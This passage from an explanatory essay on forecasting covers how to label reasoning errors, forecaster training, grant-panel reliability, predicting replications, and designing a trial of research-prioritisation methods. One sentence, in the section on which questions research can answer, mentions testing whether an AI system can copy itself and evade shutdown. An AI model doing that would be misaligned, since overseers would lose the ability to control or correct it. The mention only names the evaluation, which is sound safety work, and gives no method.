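A harder problem is that some labels don't separate mistakes from sound judgments. The formula for single forecasts counts "extreme confidence" against a forecaster, but it counts calling an outcome "inevitable or impossible" in the forecaster's favor, perhaps because some outcomes really are nearly impossible. Being sure is a mistake only if the reasons are weak, so a moderator has to look at the reasons.

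### People with a checklist

The tournament also provides some evidence about how well people use such lists. In the last season, other forecasters rated some of the explanations from 1 to 5, using a checklist of ten named principles from the project's training. Their average ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the composite score on the same explanations. The raters favoured long explanations, although forecasts with longer explanations were no more accurate. They hardly penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast.

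This result is discouraging for the moderator's list, but the comparison wasn't equal. The raters didn't see the forecasts, so they couldn't notice when someone's probability failed to match the reasons. They also gave one overall mark, while GPT-4o considered each pattern. In the 2025 data, people rated how helpful an explanation was, and their ratings did slightly better than the composite score on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16). A moderator would probably do better to check an argument for each error in turn than to form a general impression with the list in mind.

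### Whether training improves forecasts

Even a perfect correlation between errors and accuracy wouldn't show that naming errors helps anyone. GPT-4o scored these explanations ten years after the tournament, so its labels can't have influenced the forecasts. Careless people may both oversimplify and forecast badly. If a moderator taught them to stop writing "this will certainly happen", their explanations would improve, but their probabilities might stay just as bad.

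*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a Good Judgment Project experiment that comes closer to answering this. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour, and each year's tournament lasted about nine months. The table gives average Brier scores on the original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so they are twice as large as they would be on the scale used elsewhere in this discussion.

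| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

All four differences were statistically significant. They ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of the differences between forecasters, which is a large effect for an hour of training. Trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each year. Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that training improved both calibration and discrimination in the first two years. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls it a rare exception, since there is little evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions.

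But the training did much more than name biases. In the first year, one course taught people to use comparison classes (sets of similar past cases), historical trends, averages and mathematical models. Another taught them to imagine best and worst cases and question their assumptions. Both courses also warned about biases and worked about equally well, so comparing them doesn't show how much the warnings contributed. From the third year, the course gave biases less prominence and the gains were smaller, but the questions and many of the people had also changed.

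In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes was significantly associated with better accuracy. This is again a correlation, but it fits the earlier research that Chang and colleagues review, which found that teaching people to look for comparison classes does more to stop them ignoring base rates (how often such events usually happen) than telling them that people ignore base rates. They conclude that "informing people of biases is simply not enough". If that is right, the questions in the moderator's table matter more than the names of the errors.

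Training may also have worked partly by making people try harder. In the third year, trained forecasters averaged 4.27 forecasts per question, counting updates, and untrained ones averaged 1.90. Chang and colleagues left out anyone who had attempted 30 or fewer questions in a year. If training affected who gave up, the remaining groups weren't fully comparable.

Karvetski and colleagues reanalysed part of this experiment, comparing 214 trained and 199 untrained forecasters who were new in the second, third or fourth year. They found no benefit to accuracy from training, as the two groups differed by only 0.01 standard deviations. The trained forecasters wrote longer explanations, with more statistical reasoning and more facts. They also showed less simplification bias and relied less on gut feeling, although those two differences could be due to chance.

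The two results conflict less than they appear to. Chang and colleagues also found smaller gains among newcomers, of 10%, 3% and 7% in those years, and none was significant on its own. Returning forecasters gained 13% in the second year and 9% in the third. Perhaps people need practice before the training helps, or perhaps those who found it useful were more likely to return. Either way, newcomers learned to write explanations that looked better without clearly forecasting better. If a judge rewards the absence of named errors, debaters could likewise learn to make arguments that look better without being more accurate.

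Reminders at the moment of forecasting might work better than a course taken months earlier. In *ForecastCompass*, Chang, Du and colleagues (2026) tried something like this with AI forecasters, giving them written notes on earlier questions that had since resolved and updating the notes weekly. The notes included common failures and advice on when to be less confident. Forecasts with the notes had better Brier scores and calibration than those without, on two sets of questions and with two AI models. However, the notes also listed what evidence to look for, so it isn't clear that the warnings caused the improvement, and people may respond to reminders differently than AI systems do.

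### Disagreement about whether a label fits

Labels can be counted reliably only if people agree on when to apply them. Karvetski and colleagues had a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, score all the explanations, and its scores and GPT-4o's had a kappa of 0.59. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the simpler question of whether a pattern was present at all, the models agreed 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.56, which implies they would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance.

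The models' agreement varied widely across patterns. They agreed well on whether a forecaster had cited an opinion poll or used statistics, but on some other patterns only slightly more often than chance. Pairs of human raters agreed less on average, with a kappa of 0.24, though they were judging overall quality and not particular patterns. A moderator could keep only the labels on which independent readers usually agree. This would make the counts more reliable but might leave out subtle errors that matter, and two readers who agree can both be wrong.

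### Labels as weapons

A label can also help someone dismiss a sound argument. Suppose that 20% of arguments contain a certain error, and that a critic alleges it in 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Then 57% of the critic's accusations are false.

GPT-4o reported far more reasoning errors when it checked for one pattern at a time. Karvetski and colleagues took 500 of the explanations and asked about each pattern separately, without showing the model the rest of the list. It then found at least some simplification bias in 494 of them, and clear evidence in 473 that the forecaster had made a mistake in turning reasons into a probability. It had found that mistake in fewer than 1% of explanations when it scored all 60 patterns together. People may not behave like GPT-4o, but a debater who arrives hoping to prove one particular error is in a similar position. A moderator can reduce the risk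 of unfounded accusations by putting good habits on the list as well, so that critics have to consider whether an argument shows sensible simplicity before they call it simplistic.

Debaters also have an incentive to search the other side's case more carefully than their own. They may honestly miss their own errors too, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Chang and colleagues make the related point that recognising a bias does little unless people also realise they could be making the mistake themselves. The moderator could therefore have each side check its own argument against the list before hearing the other's. This won't catch errors that people can't see in their own reasoning, so somebody with no stake in the answer should check both arguments against the same list.

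The multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for a way that chains of probabilities come out too low, is a hard case because sound arguments can have the same form. The 60 patterns include decomposition as a good habit, under the name "Fermi breakdown". A judge with both labels could praise and condemn the same chain. The tournament data can't settle which label is more often right, because fewer than 1% of the explanations contained such a breakdown and the researchers dropped the pattern from their analysis. (A former participant's claim that the project's top forecasters used breakdowns all the time is hard to square with this, unless they did so without writing it down.)

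Suppose Ana accuses Ben of the fallacy because he multiplied several probabilities and got 5% for fusion. The moderator's rules require her to quote a number, so she picks his 20% for finishing construction in time. The judge asks Ben whether his estimate assumed that a reactor had worked and investors had paid for the plant. If not, Ana has found a mistake and Ben must redo the estimate. Otherwise, the label doesn't fit, and they still disagree about how long construction takes. A label such as "forgotten condition" would have been fairer to Ben because it names a mistake the judge can check for, rather than just a long chain of probabilities.

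## Whether these procedures improve research prioritisation

Once Ana and Ben know that they disagree mainly about construction times, someone could pay for a study of construction times. Research prioritisation means deciding which questions or projects get limited research time and money. The claim that decomposition or debate improves it rests on four premises:

1. The procedure finds the questions on which people's views turn.
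2. Research can answer those questions.
3. The answers would change somebody's decision.
4. The procedure picks such questions better than experts do by ordinary judgment.

If the last one fails, a funder can skip the procedure and ask an experienced colleague.

### What a study is worth

Suppose a funder can pay for a programme that relies on a cheap new lining for fusion reactors. The programme is worth 100 if the lining survives and 0 if it doesn't. The funder's alternative is worth 40 either way. Ana is 90% sure the lining will survive, and Ben gives it 5%. The funder has no reason to trust one more than the other, so she averages their forecasts and gets 47.5%.

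Without a study, Ana would choose the programme and expect 90. If a study settled the question first, she would have a 90% chance of going ahead and getting 100, and a 10% chance of switching to the alternative and getting 40. Her expected value would then be 94, so the study is worth 4 to her.

| | Ana | Ben | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lining survives | 90% | 5% | 47.5% |
| Choice without a study | Programme | Alternative | Programme |
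| Expected payoff without a study | 90 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Expected payoff with a conclusive study | 94 | 43 | 68.5 |
| Value of a conclusive study | 4 | 3 | 21 |
| Value of a study that is right 80% of the time | 0 | 0 | 11 |

If the study costs 10, both experts will call it a waste of money, because Ana is nearly sure the result will be good, Ben is nearly sure it will be bad, and neither expects to change their choice. The funder should pay for it, because she would otherwise commit to a programme she thinks will probably fail.

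The less conclusive study has no value for either expert because neither result would change their decisions. Ana would still give the lining a 69% chance after a bad result and go ahead, while Ben would give it only 17% after a good result and stick with the alternative.

A funder therefore shouldn't ask the experts what a study is worth and average their answers. For the conclusive study, that average is 3.5, a sixth of the study's value to her. Most of the study's value to her comes from finding out which expert to believe. If she could learn which one had the right probability, half the time she would follow Ana and expect 90, and half the time she would follow Ben and expect 40. Her average would be 65, 17.5 more than she expects now, and the study would then add only 3.5.

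A debate could supply some of this value without a study. If the judge picks the right expert 84% of the time, the accuracy of judges in the debates about stories, the verdict is worth about 11 to the funder. At 57.6%, the accuracy of the people recruited online, it is worth nothing, because the funder would choose the programme whatever the verdict.

These figures depend on how much the funder trusts each expert. If the funder gave Ana's forecast 90% of the weight because of her record, the combined forecast would be 81.5% and the conclusive study would be worth 7.4.

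### Finding a question that research can answer

Some evidence, mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees, suggests that structured procedures find questions whose answers would change people's views. But in the institute's project on AI risk, answering even one of the best of these questions would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

Research also can't settle every crux. Funding more research won't establish in advance whether two major powers will be at war before 2030, but a funder could pay testers to find out whether an AI system can copy itself and evade shutdown.

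Even a finished study may not settle its question. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) summarises the results of Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA that examined claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts reanalysed the original data in whatever way they thought best. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% reached the opposite conclusion.

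Researchers also repeated studies from 164 papers with new data. By the most common criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49% of the papers replicated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives 13 ways of judging success, with replication rates ranging from 28.6% to 74.8%. Two opponents could therefore accept a replication's data and still disagree about whether it succeeded. They can avoid some of these disagreements by choosing the criterion in advance, in the spirit of Kahneman's protocol.

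### Whether anyone would act on the answer

Experts can disagree sharply about something that makes no difference to a decision. If the funder's alternative were worth 3 instead of 40, even Ben would choose the programme, since he expects it to be worth 5. Ana and Ben would disagree as much as before, but a conclusive study would be worth less than 3 to each of them. Likewise, if a government would respond the same way to a 1% risk of catastrophe from AI as to a 25% risk, it would gain little from finding out which figure was right.

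Organisations also often ignore better forecasts when they can get them. Paal points out that forecasting tournaments have not shown how much their methods cost to apply or how relevant they are to decisions. By his account, American intelligence has not adopted the methods that its own tournament identified, and most organisations that tried internal prediction markets stopped using them, though many of the markets had improved accuracy. Money can't be the only reason, since the Norwegian tournament took less than half of one researcher's annual work, most of it spent writing the questions.

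Organisations may take a finished study more seriously than a forecast. A funder can easily check whether a study would affect a decision by asking its intended users what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing whatever the result, the study has no value for that decision.

### Grant panels before and after discussion

Most research funders choose projects by having a few reviewers score each proposal, and a panel often discusses the scores. This discussion is much less structured than an adjudicated debate, but researchers have tested whether it helps.

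Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, describe a 2012 study by Fogelholm and colleagues, who randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels. Both panels assessed the same 65 health-research applications to the Academy of Finland, and discussion did not make their scores more reliable. A score is reliable to the extent that it depends on the application and not on who happened to review it. According to *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, Fogelholm and colleagues found a reliability of about 0.23, where 1 is perfect. If that is the figure for a single reviewer, averaging n independent reviewers raises it to

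0.23n / (1 + 0.23(n − 1)),

so it would take about ten of them to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

Pier and colleagues ran their own test with 42 experienced reviewers for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research. They formed four mock panels and gave them applications from the same pool of 25. Three reviewers on each panel privately scored each application. If its average score was in the better half, the panel discussed it, the three reviewers announced new scores, and the other members then scored it too. The table shows agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

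| | Reviewers before discussion | Reviewers after discussion | Whole panel after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.090 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

Discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced it between panels. On the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the panels' average scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on a nine-point scale (p = 0.051).

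Part of the reason seems to be that each panel worked out for itself what the scores meant. In one panel, all three reviewers had settled on a 4 for an application, on a scale where 1 is the best. The chair said that the concerns were serious and that "four is a very high score", and all three changed to 5. Another panel's reviewers, who had started from the same average, gave the same application a 3.

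This doesn't prove that discussion made the decisions worse, since nobody knows how good the applications were. Discussion also increased the differences between groups in the Buenos Aires experiment, but averaging the answers of four groups was still more accurate than averaging those of a large crowd. A funder with only one panel can't average across groups, so its applicants wouldn't get this benefit.

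The low agreement before discussion may be due more to the choice of applications than to the reviewers. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, found no agreement among 43 reviewers who scored 25 applications independently. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, objected that all 25 had won funding on their first or second attempt. Reviewers who can tell good applications from bad ones may still be unable to rank 25 good ones. When Erosheva and colleagues looked at the full range of applications to two funders, reliability was above 0.6.

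Their objection also applies to the mock panels, because only the better half of each panel's applications received final scores. This may explain some of the fall in agreement between the panels. The growing gap on the 12 applications is better evidence, since it was measured on the same applications before and after discussion.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, so replacing the reviewers who deviate most would do little to reduce it. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and more structured reviews would help more, but expect only small gains. Scoring each criterion separately may not help. Erosheva and colleagues cite research in which reviewers agreed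 no better, and sometimes worse, on criteria such as originality and methodology than on the whole proposal.

Reported agreement is much higher in some schemes. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, on a European Union research programme, found very high agreement among reviewers both before and after they met. It suggests this may be partly because the applications were generally strong. But agreement isn't enough for choosing between applications. If three reviewers give every application 90 out of 100, they agree perfectly, but the funder can't use their scores to rank the applications.

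In a survey, *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020) found that reviewers generally think well of panel discussions. It is less clear that reviewers pick the best research. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* states its finding in its title, which suggests that a better procedure could improve considerably on ordinary judgment. However, researchers usually measure productivity by publications and citations, and a study showing that the lining fails might rarely be cited even if it saved the funder from a worthless programme.

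### Predicting which findings will replicate

Researchers can check experts' judgments about research against the results of replications. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola et al., 2021) pooled four projects in which experts answered surveys and traded in prediction markets on whether 103 published findings would replicate. The markets were right 73% of the time.

SCORE tried two methods on a much larger set of papers. *repliCATS-SCORE* describes how its repliCATS team had groups follow the IDEA protocol. The Replication Markets team used prediction markets and surveys with prizes for accuracy, according to *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. The Center for Open Science reports that the groups' predictions were right 76% of the time and the markets' predictions 78%. Both figures are for whichever measure gave the best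 result, so they may slightly overstate accuracy. Since 49% of the papers replicated, someone who always predicted failure would have been right about 51% of the time.

These results show that people know something about which findings will hold up, but not that the discussion or trading was necessary. Gordon and colleagues found useful information in simple surveys too, so a funder would want to know how much the extra hours improved accuracy.

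Forecasts like these can help a funder decide what to study, but she also needs to know the payoffs of the decision that depends on each hypothesis. Suppose that half of all hypotheses like the one about the lining are true, and that forecasters are right 76% of the time whether or not a hypothesis is true. With the same payoffs as before, a conclusive study of a random hypothesis is worth 20. It is worth 9.6 if the forecasters expect the hypothesis to be true and 14.4 if they expect it to be false, so the funder should start with the hypotheses they expect to be false. If the alternative were worth 60 instead of 40, she should start with the ones the forecasters expect to be true.

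*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) collected judgments on 100 claims, partly because better predictions could help direct scarce money for replications. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues studied more directly whether a market could choose which studies to replicate. Even if it can, a market price for the chance of replication doesn't measure how much anyone would gain from knowing the result.

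Software might eventually make the predictions more cheaply. None of SCORE's three automated methods worked consistently, but Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes some progress in a later contest. In the first round, none of the ten teams did better than always predicting 50%. All 15 teams beat that baseline in the second round, as did eight of 15 in the third. In the third round, 61% of the claims the programs rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% of those in the bottom fifth. There were only 41 claims, and the figures use each team's best model.

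### Predicting results before the research

Experts can also forecast the result of a study before anyone runs it. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academics to predict how different payments and psychological incentives would affect effort on a simple online task. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecast, and eminent academics were no more accurate than less prominent ones.

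A funder could use this method to compare proposed experiments. If experts all expect the same result from an experiment, and similar experts have usually been right, that experiment is probably worth less than one that divides them. The funder would have to collect the forecasts privately and average them herself, because experts who are very confident in their own forecasts would tell her that neither experiment was needed.

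A test in 2019 and 2020 used forecasting to cover more claims than one researcher had time to check. Forecasters predicted what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a generalist researcher, would conclude about claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, and she then investigated some of the claims. If forecasters do well on the claims a researcher checks, and don't know in advance which ones those will be, readers have some reason to trust the forecasts on the others. But the forecasters were predicting one person's conclusions, which may be wrong, and a test with one researcher and one book is weak evidence about research in general.

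### Scoring research options by criteria

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative developed a method that people already use to set priorities in global health. In outline, it works like this:

1. The organisers decide whose health they are concerned with, which diseases, and over how many years.
2. Experts propose research questions, and the organisers merge them into one list.
3. Experts privately score each question on several criteria. The usual ones are whether research can answer it, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would help the worst-off. They answer yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5), and leave out anything they don't know enough to judge.
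4. The organisers average the answers on each criterion, then average the criteria to get a score out of 100. They can give some criteria more weight.
5. They publish the ranking and show how much the experts agreed.

The method therefore uses decomposition and aggregation but no debate. It includes direct questions about two of the premises, whether research can answer a question and whether the answer would be useful. It can also be used without a discussion, which stops a senior expert from dominating.

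Averaging the criteria can produce strange results, as in this invented example.

| | Training nurses to spot pneumonia | A new vaccine | A question no study could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 95 | 60 | 0 |
| Effective | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| Deliverable | 90 | 60 | 100 |
| Disease prevented | 40 | 90 | 100 |
| Helps the worst-off | 85 | 60 | 100 |
| Average | 78 | 68 | 80 |

The unanswerable question ranks first, although money spent on it would achieve nothing. An average lets high scores on some criteria make up for a zero on another, but research can't prevent disease unless it produces an answer. Organisers could fix this by multiplying the scores or by removing questions below some minimum for answerability. The ranking also depends on the weights. If the amount of disease prevented counted three times as much as each other criterion, the vaccine would beat the training by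 74 to 67.

Experts have used the method to score a long list of questions in a reasonable time. Finding out whether its top-ranked questions are better than the ones a panel would have chosen would require funding research on both sets and comparing the results.

### A trial that could settle it

None of the studies above compares a portfolio of projects chosen with decomposition or debate to one chosen without them. The evidence for the claim that these procedures beat ordinary judgment is therefore indirect. A trial could test it as follows:

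1. A funder that can afford 50 projects randomly divides its reviewers into two teams, and gives both teams the same proposals and the same number of hours, so that neither gains just by working longer.
2. One team discusses the proposals as usual. The other splits the case for each proposal into sub-questions, estimates the answers privately, and debates the ones that divide it. Each team picks 50 proposals.
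3. The funder pays for every proposal that both teams picked. It spends the rest of its money on proposals that only one team picked, drawing equal numbers from each team by lot.
4. Before each project starts, the people who would use its result write down what they would do without it.
5. After it finishes, they write down what they will do now. Assessors who don't know which team picked the project estimate how much better or worse the new decision is.

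The lottery stops the funder from favouring one team's best ideas. A third team could use decomposition without debate to show which part of the procedure helps.

The outcome measure is the value of the decision made after the study minus the value of the decision it replaced. If the lining fails, the funder switches to the alternative and the study gains her 40. If the lining survives, the study gains her nothing, because she would have gone ahead anyway. Even well-chosen studies will therefore often score zero, so the trial needs many of them. Suppose 30% of the projects that only the ordinary team picked lead to a better decision, compared with 45% of those that only the other team picked. The trial would need about 160 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the two teams agree on 30 of the 50 projects, each round adds ten projects to each group,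 so eight funders would have to run two rounds each, preferably with new reviewers every time.

The results would also be slow to arrive. A project might take three years and the decision another two, and it could take several more to find out whether the decision was good. Reviewer agreement could be measured soonest, followed by citations, but neither measures what the funder wants to know. Random assignment shouldn't be an obstacle, since *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* describes a randomised trial of feedback in grant review.

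A pilot could take weeks instead of years if it used replications that researchers have finished but not yet published. Each team would read the original papers and choose 20 replication results to see. The organisers would reveal those results immediately and measure how much they improved the forecasts and choices of a third group, who had to decide which findings to rely on. This would test whether decomposition and debate lead teams to pick more informative questions than ordinary discussion does. However, the teams could pick only from questions that researchers had already managed to study, and the third group would face decisions that the organisers had made up.
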